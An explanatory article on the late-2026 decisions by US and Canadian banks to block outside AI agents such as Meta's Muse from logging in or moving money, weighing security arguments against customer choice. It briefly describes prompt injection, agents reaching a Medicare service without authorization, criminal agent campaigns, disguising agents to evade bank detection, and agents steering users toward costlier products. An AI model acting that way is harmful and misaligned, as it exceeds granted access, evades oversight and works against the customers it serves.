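# AI agents and bank accounts: the 2026 dispute over approved access and bans

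## What the banks blocked in October 2026, and what they left open

In October 2026, several of the largest banks and brokerages in the United States began blocking AI agents that tried to enter their customers' accounts. Some of Canada's largest banks followed within weeks. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that answers questions and also carries out tasks for a person, such as logging in to a website, comparing prices or paying a bill. The dispute concerns agents made by companies other than the banks, above all Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched that September.

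Headlines often called the banks' policies bans, as in Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada's biggest banks as fears grow* (2026), though that article's summary distinguished banks that banned agents from those only starting to limit them. In the United States, the policies were mostly narrower than a ban. Banks blocked software that signs in with a customer's password and refused to let outside agents move money. Most already let approved services read account information or were moving in that direction, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, similarly reported that outside agents could see customer accounts at four large institutions but could not move money on their own.

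A customer who asks an agent how much she spent on restaurants last month may well get an answer based on live bank data. But if she gives the same agent her password and tells it to pay the electricity bill, a bank that notices will lock the agent out.

### Three ways into an account

Software can reach a bank account by credential sharing, by a read-only connection, or by a connection with write access.

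In credential sharing, the customer gives software a username and password, and the software signs in as the customer. It can then try anything the customer could do on the bank's website, from reading old statements to sending a transfer. The practice is older than the present dispute. Budgeting apps often rely on data aggregators, companies such as Plaid that connect customers' bank accounts to other apps with their permission. TD's *Privacy and Security* page explains that some aggregators ask for the banking password itself and then use a robot to collect the information, which the industry calls screen-scraping. TD also warns its US customers that a company holding their credentials "will have access to all of your online banking information". An app that only adds up grocery bills therefore has the same access as an agent that moves savings between accounts, because the password doesn't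 restrict either of them to reading.

A read-only connection lets an app see a customer's balances and transactions without ever holding the password. The customer signs in on the bank's own page and agrees to share certain information. The bank then issues the app an access token, a revocable digital key with stated permissions. The app uses the token through an API, a connection that lets one program request data or actions from another without using the web pages made for people. The app cannot pay anyone or change anything. Mills noted that banks already grant this kind of access to budgeting programs such as Quicken.

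Write access is permission to act on an account, for example to pay, transfer or trade, and it can be limited. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to Hong's (2026) *Fortune* article *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. Customers could type a request to analyze a portfolio, set up a savings plan or place a trade. They had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

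How an agent connects to a bank account is a separate question from what it may do there. A bank could refuse every password log-in and still let an approved agent pay bills through an API, or it could approve a connection and permanently limit it to reading account data. Much of the misunderstanding about the October announcements comes from confusing the two questions, as the executives who made the announcements sometimes did themselves.

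### From the launch of Muse to the Canadian blocks

Meta presented Muse in September as an agent that could send emails, book travel and keep a calendar. According to Hong, its financial features were a focal point of the launch. Users could connect their accounts through Plaid and get personal guidance on balances, transactions and investment holdings. Plaid's announcement also listed mortgage information. These financial features only read account data, but Strickland (2026), in *Canada's Big Banks to Block AI from Accessing Personal Bank Accounts*, described Muse as able to withdraw money, transfer funds and pay bills.

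The two descriptions are compatible, because an agent's powers depend on how it entered the account. The Plaid link supplies data, while a password lets the agent use every function on the bank's website. Some people evidently did let Muse try to log in, since PYMNTS reported in mid-October that the brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking it dozens of times a week. TVB USA's *加拿大多間銀行禁止 AI 代理存取客戶帳戶* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, named both Muse and OpenAI's ChatGPT as assistants that could connect to bank accounts and credit cards with the customer's authorization.

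Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, said on its third-quarter earnings call on 13 October that "We're not going to allow just any outside agent to come in", and cited the danger of "rogue agents". A spokesperson gave Hong a more exact account, which *Fortune* published two days later. The bank refuses any outside agent it detects trying to get in with a customer's banking credentials, but continues to support "secure, customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers". Open banking lets customers share their account data with other companies through connections the bank recognizes. The spokesperson's account is the better guide to the policy, because Dimon's remark alone could reasonably be taken to mean that the bank was shutting out all agents.

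Bank of America followed on 14 October. It told the business channel CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments that an AI had authorized, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. The bank also wanted a human to approve money leaving an account, and it was working with agent providers to avoid cases in which customers could not trace funds that an agent had moved.

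Schwab held its own earnings call the same day. It looked after $13.3 trillion of client assets at the end of September, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said Schwab was intercepting unauthorized agents that tried to log in on clients' behalf. He was the only person from any of these institutions to indicate how often this happens. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a wire story published by Dunya News, quoted him as saying that he received a daily report of the blocks and that "it's not many", because people were not using agents that way in their financial lives.

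Dozens of blocks a week is very few for a brokerage of Schwab's size, though Wurster's count covers only the agents that Schwab caught. PYMNTS found that 37% of "AI power users" already treated AI as their main tool for managing finances and banking. That is weak evidence that many customers let agents log in, because power users are by definition the keenest group, and a person can rely heavily on AI for budgeting without giving it a password.

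Citi set out its policy the same week. It does not allow outside agents or assistants to log in to customer accounts or make transactions directly within its digital banking platforms, but customers can still grant certain open banking providers limited, read-only access. Citi's statement was the clearest that month because it addressed log-ins, transactions and read access separately.

The companies made these decisions themselves, but Albu reported that regulators had privately welcomed the restrictions. Albu also reported that Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid rise in consumers using agents for financial transactions. The Fed declined to comment.

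On 22 October Mills reported in Axios that major banks were detecting unauthorized agents inside customer accounts, and that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents from its platforms. The banks were also rewriting their terms of service. Two people familiar with the situation confirmed to Dunya News that large banks were stopping agents from operating inside accounts and making transactions. The evidence for Morgan Stanley's block is weaker than for the others because it comes from unnamed sources, while JPMorgan, Citi and Schwab spoke on the record. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", so the block looks like a precaution.

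The reporting does not show that Wells Fargo blocked agents, although some accounts of the episode say it did. Mills listed it among the banks "racing to contain agent risks" but attributed no particular restriction to it. Its chief executive, Charles Scharf, had spoken about agents on an earnings call on 13 October, but the remark 凤凰网 reported was only about whether agents would draw deposits away from banks, a worry he thought greatly exaggerated.

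Canadian banks announced their restrictions slightly later and in broader language. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) announced on 27 October that it would block customers from using agents for various online banking tasks, according to Forster's *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking* (2026). The next day, an RBC spokesperson confirmed that the bank was blocking outside agents from "direct access to authenticated RBC digital properties", including online banking, and conceded that this might disappoint the small portion of clients who used such tools. BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reported that statement and one from Bank of Montreal (BMO), which said it does not permit AI agents to access its digital properties or execute transactions.

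By 29 October the list of banks blocking personal AI agents had grown to four. *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents* (Lagerquist, 2026) added TD and the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC), and TVB USA, relaying inquiries by the public broadcaster CBC, reported the same four. Scotiabank was less restrictive, telling CBC that it would limit agents' access to its platforms while it monitored the concerns. CBC also asked the big banks whether they had found agents operating in customers' accounts, as the US banks had, but none answered. TD published its own announcement on 4 November, so some reports date its block a week later than others. National Bank had not yet replied to The Canadian Press's 28 October request for its position.

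Strickland still described the four Canadian blocks as current policy on 12 November.

### Policies by institution

Between 13 October and 12 November 2026 the institutions' positions stood as follows.

| Institution | What it blocks | What it still allows | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that log in with a customer's credentials or act on the account | Data sharing through open banking providers, with the customer's authorization | Protective tools of its own; no outside agents inside its systems until these are ready |
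| Bank of America | Log-ins by outside agents; money leaving an account without human approval | Reading of balances by authorized connectors | Rules on liability, in discussion with agent developers |
| Citi | Log-ins and transactions by outside agents on its digital platforms | Limited read-only access for certain open banking providers | Nothing further in its statement |
| Charles Schwab | Log-ins by unauthorized agents; movement of money | Reading of balances by authorized connectors | A controlled connection for outside AI models, with balances and research but no transfers |
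| Morgan Stanley | Access to its platforms by outside agents | Not specified | Not specified |
| Wells Fargo | No specific block reported | Not specified | Not specified |
| RBC | Direct access by outside agents to anything behind the log-in page | Not specified | Not specified |
| BMO | Access by AI agents to its digital properties; transactions by agents | Not specified | Not specified |
| TD and CIBC | Direct access to customer accounts by outside agents | Not specified | Not specified |
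| Scotiabank | Some agent access to its platforms, to an extent it did not spell out | Not specified | Monitoring of the concerns while the limits last |

### What "ban" means at each bank

People who say that a bank has banned AI agents may mean any of three things:

- **No agents at all.** An outside agent cannot reach the account by any route, even to read a balance through an approved connection.
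- **No password log-ins.** An agent cannot sign in as the customer, though it may still receive data through a route the bank has agreed to.
- **No money movement.** An agent may see the account but cannot pay, transfer or trade.

JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Schwab do not let outside agents move money by themselves, but none has banned agents altogether. PYMNTS reported that all four refuse agents that log in with a customer's password, but still let authorized connectors read balances.

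The four differ in emphasis, which could affect what each allows next. JPMorgan's spokesperson spoke chiefly about credentials. Bank of America focused on payments and demanded that a human approve money leaving an account. That would be compatible with an agent that prepares a transfer and waits for the customer to confirm it. Schwab mainly wanted control over who signs in. It plans to admit outside AI models through a server built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. According to 凤凰网, a model connected this way could fetch account balances and investment research but could not carry out transfers or other high-risk operations. So even agents Schwab has approved could not move money, at least at first, whereas Bank of America objects to payments that no person has checked.

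BMO's one-sentence statement comes closest to a ban on all agents. It rules out access to the bank's "digital properties" as well as transactions, and mentions no exception for agents that only read account information. Morgan Stanley's policy, as sources described it, could be equally broad. Neither bank said what happens to customers who already share data with a budgeting app through an aggregator.

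RBC, TD and CIBC all used the word "direct" to describe the access they banned, or let reporters use it. RBC's ban covers "authenticated" properties, meaning pages behind the log-in. Read literally, these bans stop agents from logging in with a password, and therefore from moving money that way. They do not mention agents that receive account data indirectly, from an aggregator with its own connection to the bank. Scotiabank's limits cannot be confidently matched to any of the three meanings.

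The same ban on passwords may also be harder on Canadian customers than on American ones. Citi and JPMorgan could point their customers to open banking providers as the alternative. The technology blogger Kevin Andrews told Strickland that Canada is still "working towards" a system in which authorized services could access a customer's information without the banking password. Until that system arrives, Canadians who can't share their passwords are less sure to have another way to give a service access.

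All of these policies also depend on the bank recognizing an agent. Mills's sources said that many banks could not tell whether activity in an account was following the user's directions, and that banks blocked so broadly partly because it was hard to distinguish a person from an unauthorized bot. An agent with the right password looks much like its owner. JPMorgan's statement describes what the bank does "when we detect" an agent. Banks can therefore only partially enforce a ban on password log-ins, and some customers' agents have presumably continued unnoticed.

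Some banks set conditions for lifting or loosening their blocks. Bank of America's limits depend on finishing the liability rules, and JPMorgan's refusal depends on tools it is still building. Several executives told Mills that the industry needed a middle ground because customers will want to use agents. Meta told Hong that it was developing a common standard with Sierra, which makes AI customer service software. The standard, called the Personal Agent Protocol or "Poppy", is meant to make clear to a business when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

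PYMNTS reported that JPMorgan was building Smart Cash, a "sweep" that automatically moves idle money, and that Schwab was rolling out an assistant named Charley. Neither of these in-house products gives outside agents access to accounts. Of the institutions in the table, only Schwab had described a specific technical route for outside AI models, and that route does not let them move money.

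## The banks' case for keeping outside agents out

On JPMorgan's 13 October earnings call, an analyst asked Jamie Dimon how badly agents might disrupt banking and whether "rogue agents" made it harder for banks to deploy their own, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Dimon replied that JPMorgan was neither for nor against agents, which were tools the bank already used internally and would also use to serve customers. But he warned that rogue agents could number in the thousands and that admitting outside agents was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", as Hong quoted him.

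Citi said it wanted to safeguard customers' accounts and information, Albu reported. Schwab CEO Rick Wurster told analysts on a call that a log-in by an unauthorized agent "is not a safe way for our clients to access Schwab" (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Cohen dates the call to 15 October, a day later than 凤凰网 does.

Each executive gave part of an argument. Put together, and with the missing steps filled in, it runs roughly like this:

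1. A customer who gives an agent her password gives it the power to do everything she can do online.
2. The bank often cannot tell whether the customer, her agent or a thief is using the password.
3. Banks built their fraud controls around the habits of people, and agents have different habits.
4. An agent that many customers use can repeat one mistake in many accounts.
5. Banks should therefore keep agents out until the agents can identify themselves and someone has agreed to answer for their mistakes.

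### What a password gives away

When a customer tells an agent to check her balance and do nothing else, the bank never sees that instruction. Her password doesn't restrict what the agent can do, so the only limit is the agent's understanding of her request.

That understanding can fail without anyone meaning harm, because agents misread requests. They are also open to prompt injection, in which an agent treats text planted in a web page, message or document as instructions. The danger is greater for a general assistant than for a budgeting app, because the assistant may read email from strangers and also hold a bank password.

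A shared password is also hard to take back. A customer who stops trusting one app has to change her password, which cuts off every other service that used it. Even then, she cannot know whether the app kept a copy of the data it saw. Collins (2026) reported in late October that Bank of America was warning customers not to give their passwords to AI agents (*Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*).

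The objection to sharing passwords is the strongest part of the banks' case because it holds even if the agent is honest and competent. But it applies equally to older software without AI. JPMorgan seems to accept this, since according to 金融界's summary of the call, the bank intercepts screen-scraping as well as transfers made with shared credentials. A read-only access token would remove most of the problem, so this objection alone cannot justify refusing agents that connect some other way.

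### Customer, agent or thief

A correct password shows only that whoever is logging in knows it. Criminals often steal passwords, so banks look for other signs that the user is the customer.

Some of these signs come from the log-in. The bank can check whether the device and location are familiar and whether the customer usually logs in at that hour. Other signs come from the visit, such as how quickly someone types, where they pause and which pages they open before making a payment. A new payee, an unusually large amount or several transfers in quick succession also raise suspicion. Software typically combines the signs into a risk score, and a high score prompts an extra check or a freeze.

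An agent fails many of these comparisons at once. It may connect from its developer's servers instead of the customer's phone, work at three in the morning, and move through menus without pausing. A system that has learned the customer's normal behavior can therefore mistake her agent for someone who has stolen her password.

Banks could teach their fraud systems that such behavior is sometimes innocent, but that would make the warning signs less useful against real thieves. In a made-up example, a bank sees 1,100 automated-looking log-ins in a day, 100 by thieves and 1,000 by customers. Each has a 1 in 11 chance of being a theft, which is high enough to justify a phone call. If customers then begin using agents, adding 10,000 automated-looking log-ins, and the number of thieves stays the same, the chance falls to 1 in 111. The bank must either challenge 11 times as many innocent log-ins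 or let more thieves through.

An extra check at log-in does not fully solve this. If the bank sends a code to the customer's phone, a customer who wants her agent to work will pass it on, and so will a customer whom a fraudster has deceived. In both cases the bank receives a correct password and code.

Bankers were worried about outside agents before Meta launched Muse. In June, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported that two industry leaders had told a digital banking conference that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. By October, CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), and Axios had both reported that personal agents were operating inside customers' accounts. Whether those agents caused any harm is a separate question.

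Schwab can count the agents it blocks each week, but recognizing an agent is easier than knowing who sent it. A brokerage might correctly identify a well-known assistant and still not know whether the client asked for the log-in or a thief entered the client's stolen password into his own copy of the assistant. Schwab's ability to detect agents therefore does not necessarily mean that the problem is smaller than the sources quoted by Axios suggested.

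The phrase "rogue agents" obscures this difficulty. It usually means agents that have slipped out of their owners' control, but Wurster used it for agents that log in "on the client's behalf", including those doing exactly what the client told them to do. Schwab may be unable to tell the two kinds apart, which is a fair reason to block both, but that doesn't mean most of the agents it blocks are misbehaving.

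Criminals do use agents, though. Hong cited a September research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organizations and steal more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. These agents had nothing to do with customers' personal assistants, so the case supports the narrower claim that a bank cannot treat automated activity as harmless just because many customers now have assistants.

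### One mistake in many accounts

An agent's mistake may affect many customers at once, because everyone who uses the product depends on the same model and software. A person who types the wrong account number makes one bad payment, but an update that causes an agent to pay certain bills twice could do so for every customer with such a bill. An extra $40 payment from each of 10,000 accounts would total $400,000, and it could happen overnight. Planted instructions pose a similar risk, since a message that tricks one copy of an agent has a good chance of tricking others.

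Dimon's remark about thousands of rogue agents hints at this worry, but he did not explain it or give an example. Hong linked the remark to recent incidents, including one in which agents gained unauthorized access to a public Medicare statistics service. That incident makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that an agent might access systems nobody directed it to, but it is quite different from a faulty assistant paying the wrong people from thousands of bank accounts. For now, this step of the argument rests more on how the software works than on any such event.

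Having many customers use the same agent could also help the banks. If the agent identifies itself, a bank that spots the double payments can suspend it across all its customers' accounts within minutes. If the agent logs in with customers' passwords, the bank first has to work out which sessions were the agent's. The risk of repeated error is therefore a good reason to make agents identify themselves, but a weaker reason to exclude those that already do.

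### Moynihan's two conditions

Bank of America's two conditions are human approval, which deals with failures before a payment, and traceable funds, which deal with failures after it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 attributed the human approval condition to Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive.

An agent could still prepare a payment for the customer to confirm. Her approval catches a misread request or a planted instruction only if she reads what she is approving and the bank asks her directly, for instance through its app on her phone. If the agent has her password and the confirmation button is on the website, the agent can press the button itself, and the bank will record an approval that no person gave. Moynihan's condition is therefore hard to meet when agents log in with customers' passwords.

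Many customers seem to want something similar. PYMNTS found that consumers would like an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. But a customer who has to confirm twelve small payments every evening will probably stop reading them, and one who wants her agent to move money at the best moment may be asleep then. Asking permission works best for large or unusual payments and becomes a nuisance if the bank requires it for every payment.

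The investment app Robinhood, by contrast, has since May let investors connect outside agents that can trade shares and make credit card purchases without the customer approving each transaction, Cohen reported. Financial firms therefore disagree about whether a person must confirm every payment, though Robinhood does know that an agent is connected.

Money moved by an outside agent can be hard to trace. Suppose an agent moves $5,000 from a customer's checking account to an online bank with a better interest rate, then moves it to a third institution a month later. When the customer looks for her money, she finds only a transfer out of her checking account. Her first bank can tell her where it sent the $5,000, but not where the money went next. If the agent used her password, the bank's records will also show that she made the transfer herself.

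A useful record would therefore have to identify both the agent and the customer, show what the customer had authorized, and trace the money between institutions. No bank can produce that alone, which may be why Bank of America is working on the problem with the agents' developers. Such a record would also help settle who pays when something goes wrong. Dimon said on his own call that customers who use these tools should understand that liability shifts.

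### Schwab's objection to borrowed credentials

Schwab was concerned about outside agents that use a client's credentials to operate inside its systems beyond its control, 凤凰网 reported. It did not object to AI itself.

Schwab's conduct fits that claim fairly well, since it is at least asking its business partners for the same kind of restraint it demands of Meta. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) described a limited trial in which traders could connect one AI model through Schwab's MCP server, with more clients and models to follow in the coming months. Schwab handles the sign-in, so the model does not need the client's password. Schwab was also the first custodian for independent advisers to join Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors, with read-only access. In *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails*, Burton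 (2026) reported that Schwab's Lisa Salvi was telling advisers to set permissions and arrange human review before their own AI tools touched client data.

Wurster said of the arrangement, "We are allowing LLMs to connect, but we are controlling the experience." LLMs are the large language models that agents run on. He said a growing number of clients were already trading through them, and he defended the ban on moving money by citing the risk to clients and the firm.

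Schwab lets a model buy shares but forbids it to transfer $50, even though a foolish trade can cost the client far more. The likely reason is that after a trade the client still holds shares or cash in an account Schwab can see, while money transferred to a thief may be gone for good. The rule makes sense as protection against theft, but it does much less to protect a client from an agent with bad judgment.

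Control also lets Schwab choose which models its clients may use, and Schwab has an interest in that choice because it has its own assistant to promote. The security argument can still hold if Schwab's motives are mixed, as long as the controlled route actually exists and is reasonably open. A trial with one model only begins to meet that condition.

### Whether blocking makes agents hide

Critics can reply that blocking works mainly on agents that a bank can recognize. If a bank turns away all agents that identify themselves but admits those it mistakes for people, developers who want their product to work and customers who want their bills paid would both have a reason to disguise their agents. The bank would then know less about what happens in its accounts than it did before.

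The reply is serious because the banks' argument depends on telling customers, agents and thieves apart, and a policy that discourages honest agents from identifying themselves would make this harder. Schwab could not detect the damage from Wurster's weekly count of blocked log-ins. If the count fell, the company could not be sure whether clients had lost interest or the agents had become harder to spot.

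Schwab's controlled connection is the banks' best answer. It gives agents that identify themselves access to balances, research and in some cases trading, so their developers have a reason to be open. JPMorgan's and Citi's support for open banking gives the same incentive to developers whose agents only need to read account data. The banks can add that an agent using a password has all the powers the password gives, even if it identifies itself.

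The answer is much weaker for payments, because none of the four large US institutions yet lets an identified agent send even $50 to the electric company with the customer's approval. Meta's work on a common standard suggests that at least one large developer is willing to have its agent recognized, but this makes little difference at a bank that also refuses identified agents.

Demand may be low enough to give the banks some time. According to Cohen, Wurster told a conference of financial advisers on 28 October that not many clients seemed interested in handing over their credentials, and there is little reason to disguise agents that customers don't use. But Dimon gave no date for JPMorgan's protective tools. The longer customers wait for a permitted way to pay through an agent, the stronger their incentive to use an agent the bank can't detect.

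## The case for letting customers use the agent they choose

Many of the agents that banks call unauthorized have the customer's permission. Mills told CBS News that customers had often given an agent their username and password, which breaks the bank's terms of service. Supporters of customer choice reply that the customer owns the money and asked for the help, and that the bank wrote the terms forbidding it.

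Companies that sell agents make some of the arguments for customer choice, and they have an obvious commercial interest in it. Cohen named Meta's Muse, Instinct and OpenAI's Dots as three of the products now entering consumer finance. Consumer organizations make other arguments. They would like people to have software that acts in their interest when they deal with banks and shops, but some are at least as wary of the agents' makers as the banks are.

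### Accountants, relatives and software

People already let others handle their money. A business owner gives her accountant access to the company's account. A man with dementia may rely on a daughter who holds a power of attorney, a legal document that lets her act for him. If customers may appoint an accountant or a daughter, the bank needs a good reason to refuse when they choose software instead.

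Consumer Reports, the US nonprofit best known for testing products, comes closest to this view among consumer organizations. Its *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes a "consumer-authorized agent" that puts the user's interests first. Consumer Reports has some experience in this role through its Permission Slip service, which deals with companies as the user's authorized agent.

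The comparison with human helpers does little to justify sharing passwords, though. An accountant often has her own log-in, and a daughter with power of attorney shows the bank the document. The bank then knows who is acting and can end one person's access without affecting anyone else's. The comparison is a better argument for asking banks to recognize a customer's agent than for asking them to accept a log-in they can't distinguish from the customer's own.

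A bank that has procedures for an accountant or a daughter to act for a customer still can't easily object to delegation itself. Yet none of the four large US institutions has a procedure for an outside AI agent that pays bills.

### Work that people neglect

Much of what an agent could do with a bank account is dull work, such as noticing a new fee, catching a bill before it is late, or checking whether another lender charges less. Many people never get round to this work, and companies profit as a result.

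Max Levchin, chief executive of the consumer lender Affirm, expects that to change. In a symposium report from the research center FinRegLab (2026), he predicted that people would soon have "a smarter angel on your shoulder" to tell them about the risks and benefits of financial products. He said that making money from customers' inattention was going away very quickly. Levchin has an interest in this change because Affirm competes with the banks' credit cards, but the problem he describes is familiar to anyone who has kept paying for a forgotten subscription.

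Plaid made a milder case for Muse. In the press release that Hong quoted, the company said managing money should feel like a conversation and less like moving between disconnected apps. According to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026), Plaid now supplies the same kind of link to Instinct's US users, and that link is read-only.

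The October blocks prevent less of this work than you might expect from the sales pitches. Finding a fee, spotting a bill and comparing loan rates require only read access, which the large US banks mostly still allow through approved services. But the customer has to take the last step herself. Her agent can tell her on Tuesday that a card payment is due on Wednesday, but it can't make the payment. Paying takes an organized person a minute, but the customers who most need the agent are those who ignore reminders, and they may still miss the payment.

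Banks can point out that automatic payments often solve this problem, but these payments follow a fixed schedule. A customer might have $400 in her checking account and wages arriving on Thursday. If her automatic payments take $380 for her credit card on Monday and $90 for electricity on Tuesday, she goes $70 overdrawn, even though the electricity bill isn't due until the following week. An agent with permission to schedule payments could hold the electricity payment until Friday.

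### Customers who have the most to gain

Some customers find their bank's own website hard to use. A blind person's screen reader, which reads web pages aloud, may not work with a payment form. A man with a tremor may keep pressing the wrong button. Someone with two jobs and small children may do her banking at midnight, if at all. An agent that takes spoken instructions could let these people handle their own money.

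Without an agent, some customers will ask a relative or a paid carer to do their banking, and may well share a password with them. Blocking agents doesn't protect these customers from the risks of sharing a password if they then give it to a person instead.

Their needs also complicate Bank of America's demand that a human approve money leaving an account. If the only way to approve a payment is a small button in a phone app, the rule could shut out the people who would benefit most from an agent. A spoken confirmation or a standing permission to pay the same three bills each month, up to a limit, might serve the same purpose.

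These customers would also have more to lose from a bad agent, because they may find it harder to check what it has done. The agent's maker could learn a great deal about them too, including things a payday lender would pay well to know. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn that an agent with access to many parts of a person's life can infer cognitive decline or financial distress that she never disclosed.

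### Who chooses the software

A bank doesn't tell its customers which phone to buy or which browser to use, and supporters of choice see no reason to treat agents differently. Banks do set minimum standards. A banking app may refuse to run on a phone whose owner has disabled its security features, but few people object, because any manufacturer can meet the standard. The argument for choice is stronger when a bank admits only particular partners, as in Schwab's trial with a single AI model, where Schwab makes the choice for now. Customers would mostly keep the choice if banks admitted any agent that passed a published test open to all developers.

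JPMorgan has since extended its restrictions from log-ins to cards. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported on 13 November that the bank was blocking agents from shopping with cards that customers had given them. The argument about passwords applies less well here, because a card number does not open the customer's bank account, and people regularly type theirs into the websites of shops they have never used before. JPMorgan may reasonably worry that the customer didn't want a particular purchase, but it is harder for the bank to justify letting her give her card to an unfamiliar shop and not to her own assistant.

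Customers who dislike these rules can switch banks, but competition is only a partial remedy. In *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, published in The Information in November, Yang wrote that the choice of bank would make a big difference to people who want Muse or Instinct to manage their finances. A customer could open a second account at one of these smaller banks, keep a few hundred dollars in it and let her agent pay small bills from there, which would also limit how much a mistake could cost her. Moving everything is much more trouble for someone whose wages, mortgage and bills all go through one large bank.

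In *Why AI Agents Will Live or Die on Permission*, the payments commentator Karen Webster (2026) argues that agents have had a free ride and that the market will reward those that ask first. She expects the agents that last to be the ones businesses invite in. If she is right, customers will choose from the agents their bank has accepted. They would have more choice than JPMorgan's customers have today, but less than if they could use any agent they wanted.

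### What customers seem to want

Eric Hal Schwartz's TechRadar column of 27 October, *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, shows why people who like AI may still hesitate to give it access to their bank accounts. Schwartz likes the idea of AI sorting through bills and financial paperwork, and sees the appeal of help with shopping. But he distinguishes asking an assistant for financial advice from giving it access to an account. He calls the Axios findings "exactly what I've been worried about", though he also notes that there is "no confirmed epidemic" of assistants emptying savings accounts.

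Schwartz's argument therefore gives little support to either extreme. Citi and JPMorgan refuse password log-ins but let approved services read account data, which is fairly close to where he draws the line.

The survey evidence points in a similar direction, though it is thin. PYMNTS reported in October that 37% of AI power users treat AI as their main tool for finances and banking, but those users could be a small part of the public. If one adult in ten were a power user, the finding would describe less than 4% of adults.

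PYMNTS's questions about shopping give more detail about the kind of agent people would accept. Consumers want to be asked before a purchase, and PYMNTS found that 52% also want to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout with a $300 purchase. The other 48% wouldn't necessarily leave that choice to the agent, because some of them may not want an agent to buy anything. A person's views about a $300 purchase may also be a poor guide to how she would feel about a transfer from her savings.

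These answers favor an agent that prepares a payment and then waits for approval. Bank of America says it wants something close to this, but no large US bank yet offers this much for payments by outside agents.

### Whose interests the agent serves

The comparison with an accountant or a daughter is weakest on loyalty. Someone who legally acts for another person has a duty to put that person's interests first in the matter at hand, but an AI agent's maker may owe the customer no such duty.

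*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. A human representative who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The user gets what she asked for within her budget, and may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

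An agent's maker can do the same thing on a larger scale with loans. A customer who borrows $10,000 for three years at 11% instead of 9% pays about $340 more in interest. If her agent shows her only the 11% loan because that lender pays for referrals, her approval won't protect her. She will approve the loan, and the bank will see an ordinary transaction.

Agent makers have several ways to earn money from such choices. The consultancy Oliver Wyman notes in *Will AI agents separate banks from their customers?* that Credit Karma, a marketplace for cards and loans, already collects leads for lenders inside ChatGPT. Oliver Wyman expects OpenAI to seek payment for providing the channel. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising. Neely (2026) writes in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that the company that sets an agent's default permissions will be well placed to charge for transactions,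 because most customers accept the defaults.

An incentive to steer customers doesn't prove that anyone is doing it. Smith and her co-authors give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, whose users cannot tell whether they are being steered because Amazon doesn't disclose how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. A study by the University of Washington and Princeton offers more direct evidence. It found that AI agents became more likely to suggest expensive products and risky ones such as payday loans after OpenAI added advertisements to ChatGPT, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Lindsay Owens Asks “How Do We Stop AI Agents …”*. Groundwork campaigns against corporate pricing practices and was summarizing other people's research, so its account deserves some caution. If the finding holds up, it seriously weakens the claim that agents are a cure for costly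 borrowing.

Some consumer advocates are pessimistic about agents. On 13 October, the day of Dimon's remarks, Ben Winters argued in the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* that agents were ideal for surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to work out how much each customer is willing to pay. He also argued that the companies that make agents gain more data and trust while taking on even less responsibility.

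Consumer Reports has tried instead to define what a trustworthy agent should do for its user. Its Consumer Finance AI Standard sets out nine principles for financial products that use AI. A duty of loyalty requires the product to put the customer's financial interests ahead of those of the company and its partners. Another principle gives the customer the right to oversee and override what the product does for her. A "duty of vigor" requires the product to point out rights and options she may not know she has. An agent that met this standard would do the neglected work Levchin described and give the customer more reason to trust it. But the standard is not law, so companies can ignore it.

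US law does little to fill the gap. Smith and colleagues found no requirement for agent makers to disclose conflicts of interest. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the AI cases they describe concerned companies that had exaggerated what their products could do. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August, would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers to the user's detriment. Smith and her co-authors would go further and make agent makers fiduciaries, who must by law act in the client's best interests. They doubt that disclosure would be enough, since customers can't judge a recommendation without seeing the options the agent rejected.

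The agent makers have mostly answered other questions. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks blocked agents, and pointed to the Personal Agent Protocol. Neely observes that the protocol's announcement includes less about what happens when the agent's interests and the customer's diverge. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* describes a workshop on that problem attended by people from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but attending did not commit their companies to anything.

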